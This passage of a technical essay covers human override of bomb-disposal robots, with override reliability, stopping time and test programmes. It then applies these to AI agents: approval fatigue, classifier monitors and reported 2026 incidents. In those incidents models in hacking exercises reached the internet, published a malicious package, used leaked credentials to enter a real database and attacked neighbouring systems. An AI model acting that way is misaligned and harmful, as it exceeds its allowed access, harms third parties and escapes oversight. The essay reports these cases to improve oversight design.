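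In one of these tests, transmitters in the 1,760 MHz band knocked out video links at 2.4 GHz. A designer therefore can't assume that a stop on its own frequency will survive whatever disrupts the video. The team has to test both links together, with its jammers on. Remley also urged robot makers to avoid unlicensed frequencies because of the danger of interference during bomb disposal.

### Multiplying the chances

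An override succeeds only if every step succeeds. As an illustration, suppose the operator notices the fault with a probability of 0.95 and then decides correctly with a probability of 0.98, the command reaches the robot with a probability of 0.99, and the robot executes it with a probability of 0.999. Multiplying these gives a 92% chance of success, so about one override in 13 fails.

| | Notice | Decide | Command arrives | Robot obeys | Success |
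|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 92% |
| Better noticing | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 96% |
| Near-perfect radio | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 93% |

The near-perfect radio adds only one percentage point because the radio caused few of the failures. Helping the operator notice the fault adds four points. A team with these figures should pay for a better camera view or a force warning before it buys another radio.

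Multiplying the figures gives the right result only if each one is the chance that a step succeeds in a real emergency, given that the earlier steps succeeded. A radio's average reliability can be misleading here, because the same fault can freeze the video and block the stop. The radio may work 99% of the time over a whole day, but some emergencies happen because it has failed and the operator is steering by an old picture. If the radio is down in 10% of emergencies, the chance of success is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.999, or 84%.

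Shared faults are even more misleading when a designer adds a backup. Suppose a second technician watches the same video and has another stop button, and each technician's override fails about 8% of the time. Both buttons use the same radio, which fails 1% of the time by itself, so the chance of both overrides failing is about 1.6%, even if the two technicians notice and decide independently. Multiplying 0.08 × 0.08 gives only 0.6% because it treats the two failures as fully independent.

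A heartbeat signal helps more here than a second stop button, because the robot stops when it loses the radio link. In the example where the radio is down in 10% of emergencies, a heartbeat would raise the chance of a successful stop from 84% to about 94%, provided that the robot stops soon enough and stopping is safe.

### Stopping in time

A successful override also has to meet the time condition behind the speed limits for driving under a veto. In general form, it is:

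time to notice + time to decide and press + latency + time for the robot to stop < time until harm

Suppose the gripper catches a strap with 10 cm of slack while moving at 5 cm/s, so the bag will move in 2 seconds (these numbers are again illustrative). The operator takes 0.8 seconds to notice the fault once it is on the screen and 0.4 seconds to decide and press stop. Latency adds 0.5 seconds, and the arm takes 0.2 seconds to halt. The total is 1.9 seconds, so the arm stops just before the bag moves. If the latency rises to 0.7 seconds, the total is 2.1 seconds and the bag moves.

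The probabilities in the chain must all use the same time limit. An operator who notices 95% of faults within 10 seconds may notice far fewer within one second, so a figure of 0.95 from a 10-second trial would be much too high for the caught strap. For a heartbeat, the timeout replaces the operator's reaction time and the latency, so the timeout plus the stopping time must be shorter than the time until harm.

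Slowing the arm to 2.5 cm/s would give the operator in this example 4 seconds instead of 2. A force limit on the gripper would react faster than the operator. If it triggers within 0.1 seconds of the strap tightening and the arm takes another 0.2 seconds to halt, the arm moves at most 1.5 cm at its original speed. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the strap can stretch before the bag moves.

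## Testing the scheme before use

The calculation for stopping in time depends on figures that differ between robots and operators, such as how quickly a technician notices a caught strap. A team can measure these figures in a four-stage test programme, with each stage adding a new kind of problem to the same tasks. The order matters because a team that cuts the link before its operators know the robot won't be able to tell a bad design from a lack of practice.

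| Stage | What to record | What sends the design back |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks without faults | Time, failed attempts, contacts with the device, workload | More contacts with the device than under manual control |
| Added delay and lost video | Latency, stopping distance, time to notice a frozen picture | The robot overruns clear ground at a speed its software allows, or shows an old picture without a warning |
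| Unannounced errors by the robot | Missed faults, time to stop, movement of the device, needless stops | An operator misses a fault that moves the device, and nothing on the robot would have prevented it |
| Lost link at the worst moment | Every movement after the cut, the state of the disruptor, what happens on reconnection | Any movement outside the planned lost-link behaviour |

Every stage needs an inert device that records when something touches or moves it. The team should decide what counts as failure before the first run, because a bad result is easy to excuse afterwards.

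### The NIST and ASTM tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built a test bed for EOD robots in the mid-2000s. Scholtz, Theofanos and Antonishek (2006), in *Development of a Test Bed for Evaluating Human-Robot Performance*, explain that NIST could already test the robots' capabilities but also needed to know how well operators could use them in critical situations. The test bed therefore measured the operator and the robot together, especially the interface between them.

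NIST has since worked with the standards body ASTM International on a much larger set of tests for "response robots", which include bomb-disposal robots. ASTM's *Subcommittee E54.09 on Response Robots* lists 24 published standards, nearly all for ground robots. The standards cover climbing stairs, crossing rough ground, seeing fine detail, radio range, endurance and searching. Several tests of the arm, such as touching or aiming at a target and extracting an object, are still drafts.

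These tests are a good source of tasks for the first stage. NIST's *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots* recommends the smallest version of the test course, with 60 cm of clearance at the sides, for robots that will work in trains and buses. It also describes a task in which the robot, with its operator sitting 150 m away, enters a commuter bus and removes a briefcase, a backpack and a box from under a seat, on a seat and on an overhead shelf. The robot should disrupt in place any package it can't remove.

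The robot's developer supplies an "expert" operator, whose score is taken as the best the robot can do. Other operators can then compare their scores with the expert's. NIST's *Ground Robot Tests* suggests calling anyone who reaches 80% of the expert's rate an expert and anyone below 40% a novice. By October 2024, more than 250 civilian and military bomb technicians had used the tests.

To pass, a robot must complete 10 repetitions without a failure, 20 with no more than one, or 30 with no more than three. NIST describes this as showing 80% reliability with 80% confidence. That description fits, because a robot that succeeds exactly 80% of the time has about a one-in-five chance of passing. But developers may repeat a test and withhold the results they don't like. A second or later attempt must include all 30 repetitions. Even so, a robot that succeeds 80% of the time would have about a 38%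 chance of passing at least once in three attempts, so a buyer should ask how many attempts the developer made.

In the sample form in NIST's test guide, an imaginary robot loses a track, flips over and drops its camera during 30 repetitions on a 45-degree staircase, and still passes. The test allows someone to walk up to the robot and repair it after each failure, which nobody could do beside a bomb. NIST lets sponsors set a stricter standard, and a bomb-disposal team should set one.

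None of the titles on ASTM's list mentions override, takeover, emergency stops or lost links. In June 2011 NIST had prototype tests for "lost comms behaviors" and "lost power behaviors", but neither is among the 39 tests in the mobility part of NIST's *Ground Tests* (2022). The dexterity part includes placing a disruptor and cutting straps, but it includes emergency stop buttons only as objects for the robot's arm to operate. ASTM (2016) said that its expanded set would measure the reliability of autonomous behaviours, yet the current titles mostly concern what the robot can climb, see and reach, so an EOD team will have to write most of the later stages itself.

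### Practice before comparison

In the first stage, technicians do the same tasks with manual control and with the new scheme. The comparison can go wrong if they are still learning.

Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2023) measured how much people improve with practice in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*. Twenty people each drove a simulated wheeled robot through a search-and-rescue course and back five times, using the same joystick and autonomous modes as in the earlier Birmingham maze experiment. Only the human could switch modes in one group of ten, while in the other group the robot could switch as well. Before starting, everyone had 20 to 25 minutes of training and had to complete an obstacle course within a time limit and without a collision.

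| Average time to finish | First run | Fifth run | One expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the human switches | 290.8 s | 280.1 s | 273 s |
| Human or robot switches | 291.5 s | 281.6 s | 272 s |

Both groups improved significantly, by about 10 seconds, but after about 75 minutes they were still significantly slower than the expert. The expert was one of the experimenters and did a single run with each scheme, so those times are only a rough guide to the best possible performance. But Chiou and colleagues cite another experiment in which people driving a robot through a narrow opening were also still improving after an hour.

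Ten seconds is 3% to 4% of the time for a run, about the same proportion by which free switching beat teleoperation in the maze experiment. A team that tested manual control first and assisted planning second could therefore measure an advantage of that size for assisted planning even if the two schemes were equally good. The researchers concluded that learning partly explained an earlier result in which letting the robot switch modes had seemed better. In the new experiment, the two groups' times did not differ significantly.

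Having half the technicians start with each scheme removes much of this bias. It doesn't correct for unequal experience. Technicians may have used manual control for years and the new scheme for an hour, which makes the new scheme look worse than it would after a few months in service.

The best remedy is to let each technician practise with each scheme until their times and errors stop improving, before the comparison starts. The Birmingham team recommends checking for this during training, comparing no more than three conditions in one experiment, and allowing more time for an arm than for a vehicle because an arm has more to control. If the technicians are still improving when the time runs out, the test report should give their results run by run, because an average would hide that results with one scheme were catching up to those with another.

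Practice may also change how people use the automation. The expert let the robot drive about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the participants on their fifth run, although the difference was significant in only one group. A trial with beginners may therefore overestimate how much experienced operators will rely on the robot.

To measure workload, NIST records the percentage of time the operator spends interacting with the robot. This figure is easy to collect but can mislead, because an operator anxiously watching the arm with hands off the controls would count as idle. Testers should also use a questionnaire such as NASA-TLX.

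### Adding delay and losing the picture

In the second stage, the technicians repeat the tasks while equipment between the control unit and the radio delays the signals. The team should delay the commands and the video separately, then together, and include some variable delays. ASTM (2024) lists a standard practice for imposing communications impairments on automated ground vehicles, which could be a starting point. ASTM's test for video latency is still a draft.

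Delay inside the robot can also distort a comparison. Fong, Kaber and colleagues warn in *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction* that a robot's processing time, such as the time it takes to plan a path, can confuse any measure based on time. If assisted planning takes 3 seconds longer because the prototype has a slow computer, the team should record those seconds separately, because a faster computer might remove them without any change to the control scheme.

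At each delay, the tester should order some stops without warning and measure how far the robot travels before stopping. The longest distance matters more than the average, since the robot has to stop within the clear ground every time. If it doesn't, the software's speed limit is too high for that delay.

Next, the tester should freeze the video while the commands still work. The operator may push the stick again and unknowingly drive the robot forward. If that happens before the control unit gives a warning, the display needs redesigning. Later, the tester should block the commands while the video still works. The operator can then see the robot still moving after letting go of the stick, and the tester should check whether the heartbeat stops it in time.

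It is also worth timing how quickly the technician regains situation awareness when the picture returns. Using robots it had assessed in August 2006, NIST proposed measuring how long an operator takes to acquire situation awareness when driving through a maze. In an EOD version, a tester could blank the screen, move the arm to an unfamiliar position and restore the picture. The technician would then say where the gripper was and what it was touching before moving the arm. A quick but wrong answer should count as a failure, because in a real takeover it would lead to a wrong movement.

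### Faults nobody has announced

The third stage tests whether the operator notices when the automation is wrong. NIST's standard tests can't show this because they are "not intended to surprise anybody", and operators are encouraged to practise them. In the plutonium experiment, a message announced the failures. In the learning experiment, participants knew that the robot's laser scanner would become unreliable, but not when. Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that this removed the element of surprise.

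Even a vague announcement makes operators seem more attentive than they would be on a real job, because someone who expects a fault in the next five minutes watches more closely than someone on their fiftieth uneventful job. Most test runs should therefore contain no fault. The team can tell technicians that the programme includes equipment problems, but not which runs have them or what will go wrong. A technician who has met one fault will be looking for another, so each technician's first response is the most realistic and the team should analyse it separately.

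How the tester creates a fault affects how easily the operator can see it. Suppose the software mistakes a strap for part of the seat and plans a path through it. The preview would show that path and the arm would follow it. If the tester instead pushes the arm off a correct path, the operator can spot the difference between the preview and the video. The tester should therefore corrupt the planner's input and let the error spread to the preview, the display and the arm.

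One existing NIST task is similar to the caught strap. Jacoff, Virts and Saidi describe a training course with a tarpaulin that can entangle the robot, so that operators learn to recognise entanglement and back out. An EOD team could add a similar hazard to an automatic drive without telling the operator.

Fong and colleagues divide an operator's response time into the time it takes to receive the robot's request for help, to notice it, to understand and plan, and to act. They start the clock either when the robot asks for help or when the operator recognises the problem. Neither works for an unannounced fault, because the robot doesn't ask for help and starting at recognition leaves out the time the operator took to notice. The clock should start when the fault first becomes visible on the screen. A tester could time the steps afterwards using NIST's method of recording four synchronised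 videos, two of the robot and two of the operator's screen and hands.

The tester should count missed faults separately from reaction times. If eight technicians stop the arm after an average of 2 seconds and two never notice the fault, the average omits the two misses and makes the scheme look safer than it is. The tester should also count unnecessary stops in the runs without faults, because an operator who stopped the arm every few seconds would catch every fault but never finish the task.

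A missed fault doesn't always mean the design is bad. If the gripper's force limit stopped the arm before the bag moved, the protection worked. If the bag moved, the designer should find out which step failed before changing anything, since a better camera view won't help a technician who saw the strap tighten but pressed the wrong button.

### Why students are poor stand-ins

Students are inexpensive to recruit and easy to find, and most of the experiments on automation failures used them. They can help find a confusing button or a badly worded warning before technicians spend time on the robot, but their results do not predict well how a technician will perform.

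Like the novices in the drilling experiment, students are poor at manual control and so gain more from the robot's help than a technician would. They also can't judge what a slight movement of a strap might mean. These differences make automation look more helpful than it would be to technicians. But a student who first saw the robot an hour ago has had no time to become complacent, whereas a technician may have watched it work perfectly for months, so the student might do better in a test of noticing faults. Because the biases run in different directions, a designer can't correct the students' results by a fixed amount.

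The developer's expert is unsuitable for the third stage for the opposite reason. The expert shows what the robot can do at its best and probably knows how the software tends to fail, but an override has to work for the ordinary technician on duty. NIST calls remote operation a "very perishable" skill, so the team should also include technicians who haven't driven the robot for several weeks.

### Cutting the link at the worst moment

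In the fourth stage, the tester should cut the link when the robot is halfway up the carriage steps, when the arm is moving above the bag, when the gripper is holding the strap and when the disruptor is armed. The tester should also cut it during a handover between two operators, when each may think the other has control. Cutting the link while the robot is parked on a platform tests very little. The disruptor should have no charge for these tests, but its firing circuit should be live so that the tester can check whether the circuit disconnects.

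The team should cut the radio signal itself, because a "simulate lost link" button in the software may bypass the part that would fail. The cuts should vary in length to test each heartbeat timeout. The team should also test a signal that keeps dropping out and returning, because it may repeatedly reset the timer. The tester should push the stick several times while the link is down, then restore it. If the robot then moves without a new command, it has kept the old ones.

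One wrong movement at this stage should send the design back for correction, even after a hundred correct ones. Engineers design the robot's response to a lost link, and a wrong response usually has a cause they can find and fix.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an override fails with probability p each time. The chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

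(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a perfect record would be less than 5%.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
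| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first three figures come from the exact equation, because 3/n is too high when n is small. A robot that fails one time in four could still complete ten repetitions without a failure, which is enough to pass a NIST test.

If one trial fails, the total number of trials needed to claim a failure rate below 1% rises to about 475. A team can't ignore the failure and restart the count unless it has found the cause and changed the design.

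An automatic rig can test the stop circuit enough times to meet these numbers. If it sends a stop, checks that the motors have halted and resets the robot every 20 seconds, it will finish 3,000 trials in under 17 hours. The trials should include low batteries, a hot motor and a loaded arm, because 3,000 identical trials would show only that the stop works in one situation.

Testing an operator on 300 faults isn't practical. If one run in ten contains a fault and each run lasts 10 minutes, reaching 300 faults takes 3,000 runs, or 500 hours. A small group of technicians would stop being surprised long before the end, and repeated trials with the same person aren't independent. Giving each technician only one surprise fault would take 300 technicians. In 2015, four US exercises together trained just over 200 bomb technicians on the NIST tests, according to Jacoff and colleagues. Even if 200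 of them had each met one unannounced fault on the same robot and all had caught it, the upper bound on the rate of missed faults would have been 1.5%.

A more realistic trial might have 12 technicians, the number of expert operators in the MIT comparison of interfaces. Even if all 12 notice the fault, the team can't rule out a miss rate of 22%, so the designer should ask whether the robot would be acceptably safe if operators missed roughly one fault in five. If it wouldn't be, something on the robot has to catch that fault, or the operator has to do that part of the job by hand.

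### Component tests, simulation and field records

Component tests can show that the radio, the stop circuit and the brakes each work thousands of times, but they can't make up for uncertainty about the operator, because every step in the chain has to succeed. With only 12 technicians tested, cutting the stop circuit's failure rate from 1% to 0.1% hardly changes what the team can claim about the whole override. Component tests also miss faults that appear only when the parts work together. For example, a video encoder may use so much of the radio's capacity that the stop command arrives late.

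Simulation lets a team try thousands of bag positions, delays and planning errors without wearing out a robot, so it is good for finding software faults. But a test that finds no faults covers only what the simulation includes. The Birmingham researchers chose a simulator partly to avoid changes in lighting and unpredictable loss of the wireless signal. That was sensible for studying learning, but an EOD team needs to know about those problems. A simulated strap may also slide smoothly off a gripper where a real one would catch.

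Technicians can also practise on a simulator, and more of them can take part because the robots stay in service. They know that nothing will explode, but they also know this in a field test with an inert device. A computer model of the operator provides much weaker evidence. If the programmer assumes that operators notice 95% of faults, 3,000 runs of the model will give a rate of about 95%, which only repeats the assumption.

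Records from real jobs involve the right operators and real surprises and pressure, but they build up slowly. Suppose a robot made an error that required an override on one in 100 of the British Army's annual calls, which number about 2,500. Even if every call involved a robot, and not all do, it would take 12 years to collect 300 cases. The records may also leave out the most important cases. An operator who stops the arm knows that something went wrong, but if the operator misses a fault and it happens to do no harm, nobody may ever notice it.

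The control unit can fill some of this gap by saving the video, the commands and the forces on the gripper for every automatic movement, so that a reviewer can check a random sample for missed faults. The log should also record the software version. NIST wants developers to repeat the whole set of tests after any change to a robot's configuration, and a new planner can change the robot's behaviour as much as a new arm. Years of safe operation with the old planner provide little evidence about errors that only the new one makes.

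## Which findings hold for partially autonomous AI

The robots discussed so far run on software that calculates a route or an arm path using rules written by engineers. Two newer kinds of system also work partly by themselves under human supervision. One is a machine controlled by a learned policy, a neural network trained through examples or trial and error to turn camera images into movements. The other is a software agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools, for instance by running commands, editing files or sending messages.

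A finding from robot control carries over only if the condition behind it still exists.

| Finding | What it depends on | Learned machines | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a whole plan beats approving each small step | A preview of everything that will happen | Holds with changes | Holds with changes |
| A veto works only if the person can stop the action before it does harm | Enough time between the first visible sign and the harm | Holds | Fails as a human safeguard on single actions |
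| People who only monitor lose track | Long stretches without trouble | Holds | Holds, on indirect evidence |
| The stop belongs outside the controlled software | Harm that ends when the machine stops | Holds | Holds with changes |
| The safe state depends on the task | Jobs that are dangerous to leave half done | Holds | Holds |

### Machines driven by learned policies

A veto requires enough time to intervene, whether the machine is a self-driving car or a tracked robot. Researchers have measured takeovers far more often in cars than in bomb disposal. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back the wheel when there was no emergency, which took them between about 2 and 26 seconds. At 30 m/s, a car travels 60 m in 2 seconds and 780 m in 26 seconds, so a system designed for the average driver would give the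 slowest drivers far too little time.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took over more slowly if they were holding a device or looking at another task, which fits the finding that people lose track while a machine does the work. They were faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. That supports analysing each person's first surprise separately. The car usually told the driver to take over, so most of the measured takeover times, like those in the plutonium-handling experiment, exclude the time needed to notice a problem.

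Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, avoids sudden takeovers by remote staff. When a car can't resolve a situation, it sends a question to a remote helper, who answers it or suggests a path while the car continues to steer and brake itself. A slow link can therefore delay the journey but doesn't affect braking. This method resembles assisted planning, except that the car triggers the request for help.

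A designer who wants each person to help many robots has to plan for enough people to answer when the robots all ask at once. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a human helper to confirm first. Each request may well have been sensible on its own, but Waymo later explained that a surge of them had delayed the answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

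Approving a whole plan is harder with a learned policy because there may be no such plan to show. A conventional planner calculates the complete arm movement before the arm moves. Many learned policies generate only the next short movement, then use a new camera image to generate the one after it. An operator who approves "pick up the bag" therefore isn't told where the arm's elbow will go. The designer can instead have the operator approve limits, such as a region the arm must stay inside, a top speed and a maximum force, and use separate software to enforce them.

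An independent stop matters at least as much on a partially autonomous robot as on today's robots, because nobody can inspect a neural network and find every image that would make it fail. The state in which the machine should stop still depends on the situation. In October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software misjudged the type of collision and pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about 6 m. Pulling over is a good response to a minor collision, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

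### Approving a software agent's work

Software agents have produced far larger records of human approval than any robot. Much of the data comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, it used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

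Users approved 97% of these permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That proves little by itself, because most of the requests were probably harmless. The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers working on code in a test environment. Once per session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

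This is close to the experiment on habit that bomb-disposal research lacks, because it compares early approvals with late ones. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a technician beside a bomb. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose the moment for the dangerous command, and the people who reached a fiftieth request may have been those who clicked fastest. Anthropic also had a product to support, "auto mode", in which a second AI model called a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026.

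The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only 6 that it allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943, about half a percentage point more. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, matching their overall rate of 13.6%. They apparently found those commands harder than the rest. A second check adds less protection when it shares faults with the first, as in the reliability chain for a robot's stop.

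Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of the rejected plans may have been safe but not what the user wanted. Still, the difference suggests that people read plans more carefully, which is good support for having them approve a whole plan.

However, the approval has to cover something different for an agent. A robot arm follows the path in its preview, whereas an agent's plan is usually a written outline, and the agent chooses its commands later, perhaps after an error that the plan didn't cover. The approval should therefore come with limits that other software enforces, such as which folders the agent may change and which servers it may contact. The agent should have to ask again before going beyond those limits.

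The approval setting also has to work as labeled. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. It reports that Claude created an email draft without asking, although the user had selected "Needs approval", apparently because an automatic reviewer had cleared it. In ChatGPT's agent mode, the researchers found no way to set permissions for the remote browser, so users could neither approve nor deny what the agent did there. A user who wrongly thinks every action is waiting for approval has mode confusion, even when the action is as harmless as creating an unsent draft.

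*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that if people approve everything as a formality, an assessor should treat the agent as more autonomous than its settings indicate. The assessor can check for this by measuring how long people take to approve proposals, how often they edit or reject them, and whether they catch deliberately wrong ones, which the tester blocks before they can do damage. The same measurements would suit an EOD robot with assisted planning.

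### From approving to interrupting

With experience, many users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from the user's instruction until the agent stops. In the terms used for robots, these users were moving from in-the-loop to on-the-loop control.

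Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That may be right, but users who no longer refuse actions in advance have more to interrupt, so the rate could rise without anyone watching more closely. The Decoder, a technology news site, used a more cautious heading for its report on the same data, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many faults people missed. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The next, at 17%, was that Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much, which is the easiest kind of trouble to spot.

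Independent data show a similar rate. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log their work with coding agents. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and objected to the agent's output in another 45.7%, usually with a correction or failure report. Objections to finished output were therefore about ten times as common as interruptions.

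The two sources differ on how often agents ask for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It also stopped more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely asked, even though about 69% of their data came from Claude Code. Differences in the populations studied and in what counted as a question may explain some of the disagreement. A team that relies on its agent to ask for help should check how often the agent does so on the team's own work.

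Correcting finished work is reasonable in programming because a developer can discard bad code before anyone uses it. In the SWE-chat data, users kept only about 59% of agent-written code in the versions they saved. The operator of an EOD robot, however, would have to correct the arm before it pulled the strap.

Some software actions, such as sending an email to a customer, are equally final, and for these the time condition becomes a serious problem. Suppose an agent takes two actions a second and its user needs 5 seconds to notice a bad one and press stop. The agent will have taken ten more actions by then. If the user watches 20 agents in turn for 10 seconds each, every agent runs unwatched for 190 seconds at a time, or 380 actions. A designer can slow a robot down near the bag, but an agent slowed enough for a person to follow it would lose most of its value.

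The time condition still holds, but a person usually can't meet it for single actions, so a classifier or a fixed permission has to block the dangerous ones. The developer can also add time, for example by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes, and reserve human approval for the few actions that nobody can undo.

Irreversible actions may be rare enough for a person to examine each one properly. In a sample of nearly one million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8%, or one in 125, were irreversible. The SWE-chat developers gave about 229,000 instructions, which led to 2 million agent actions, or roughly nine per instruction. If the same share of those were irreversible, a user would be asked to approve one about every 14 instructions. The 0.8% estimate is rough because Claude classified the actions individually, while harm can come from a series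 of actions that each look harmless. Even at that rate, the sample would include about 8,000 irreversible actions, which is a lot if nobody checks them.

### When finished work piles up

When people check finished work, the bottleneck moves to the end of the job. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technical chief had told them to double their output with AI. The measure was the number of pull requests, proposed changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the product.

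The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automatic review grew from about 19% to 84%.

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers apparently had limited attention, and the extra pull requests were approved without it. Some reviewers may have read the code carefully before approving it without comment, but the approvals alone don't show whether they did.

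The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which counts against a collapse in review. He and colleagues also take it as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that reversals don't capture some defects or the slower damage from code that becomes hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI. Bomb disposal has no equivalent of reversing a change, so a similar fall in checking could do harm before anyone noticed it in the statistics.

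SWE-chat offers another hint that people check less when the agent does more. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote virtually all the code that the user saved. Users kept 65% of the agent's output in those sessions, compared with 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. Yet an automatic scanner found about 3.2 times as many security weaknesses per line in the agent-written code as in the jointly written code. Baumann and colleagues say users may have kept more because the output was better or because they scrutinized it less, and the scanner's result makes the second explanation more plausible.

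These studies and the falling refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment make it likely that people who supervise agents lose track of what the agents are doing, much as robot operators do. The evidence is indirect, because none of the studies paused the agent and asked its user what it was doing, as the US Army experiment did with robot operators. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests measuring a handover by how long the person takes to acknowledge it and to gain competent control, and by what the agent does in the meantime. Those measurements would be much easier to compare with robot takeovers than approval and interruption rates are.

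### A thousand agents and almost no supervision

The strongest challenge to the robot findings comes from mathematics. In August 2026, a small team at Anthropic had AI agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which they finished in 11 days. Anthropic credits the attempt to its researcher Tianyi Peng and reports that the agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to Anthropic's technical paper, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem.

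That run used dozens of agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a second run with 1,000. A Russian account, iXBT.com's *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов* (2026), reports that one lead agent directed 999 helpers with almost no human intervention, and that they finished in 28.7 hours. No person could have followed the whole run as it happened. After about 27 minutes, the lead agent postponed 47 of the 60 statements it had to prove and moved nearly all the helpers to ten others. Near the end, about 750 helpers worked on the hardest part, which they had divided into 2,418 smaller tasks.

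The Australian operators found three or four search robots demanding because they had to judge whether each was making progress. Nobody had to do this for the thousand mathematical agents, since Lean accepted or rejected every result and a wrong attempt wasted only computing time. People did have to make sure that the one-line goal stated the right theorem and that the agents could do no damage elsewhere. Anthropic used several layers of safety controls to prevent such damage.

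One person can therefore direct very many agents if a computer can reliably check the result and mistakes do little harm. Ordinary programming meets these conditions only partly, because automatic tests catch some faults and miss others. Opening a suspect bag meets neither condition, so this success doesn't justify giving one EOD technician a dozen robots.

### A boundary that nobody had closed

It is easy to give users a way to stop an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents and their safety features, records that a Claude Code user can pause or stop it at any time. But a stop control works only if somebody knows there is a reason to use it and stopping the agent ends the harm. In several incidents in 2026, neither condition was met.

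Anthropic reported in July 2026 that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models were taking part in hacking exercises in which they had to find secret information on a fictional company's computers. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them a way to reach it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, a follow-up published in September, added a fourth incident. It had happened in January and Anthropic found it in August, so the time to notice, as used in the time condition, was about seven months.

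Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a person watching throughout could have intervened. In the most serious run, the model Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and published a malicious software package on a public site roughly 1,400 actions later. Fifteen outside computers installed the package, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies examining new software. One company's computer leaked its access credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

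The site removed the package within an hour. If a supervisor had pressed stop just after the upload, the model would have halted, but people could still have downloaded the package. Stopping an agent should therefore end the program, cancel the agent's passwords and access keys, block its network connection and halt any other programs it has started. Someone then has to find out what the agent has already sent out, which may take far longer than stopping it.

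The incidents also show that a restriction is weak when it exists only in the agent's instructions. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run and inserted a reminder to leave alone any system not named in the task. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% if it had come three turns earlier. Like a robot's stop, the restriction belongs outside the controlled software, for example in a network block, which works regardless of the model's reasoning.

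The tester should also try to get past the block from every machine and account the agent might reach. Mythos 5 got out by using credentials it found during the exercise, and in another incident a model got out through its target machines, which had their own internet access. In both cases, a check from the agent's own computer might have shown no way out.

The incident with the target machines also began with something like a lost link. The model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model, which had no instructions for this, went looking for its target and attacked neighbouring computers belonging to other organisations. In replays, researchers added a command that let the model end the task if its environment had failed. When the replays started from the point where the target disappeared, the model gave up within four turns every time. When they started later, with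 the model already considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of replays. An agent needs to have a planned way to end an impossible task before it starts improvising.

How an AI agent can stop safely depends on the job. A coding agent that has edited half the files in a test folder can stop immediately. If it is halfway through moving customer records between two databases, stopping immediately may leave some records in neither, so it should first finish the current batch or restore the old copy. If it may be leaking data, cutting its connection matters more than leaving its work in a consistent state.

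### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

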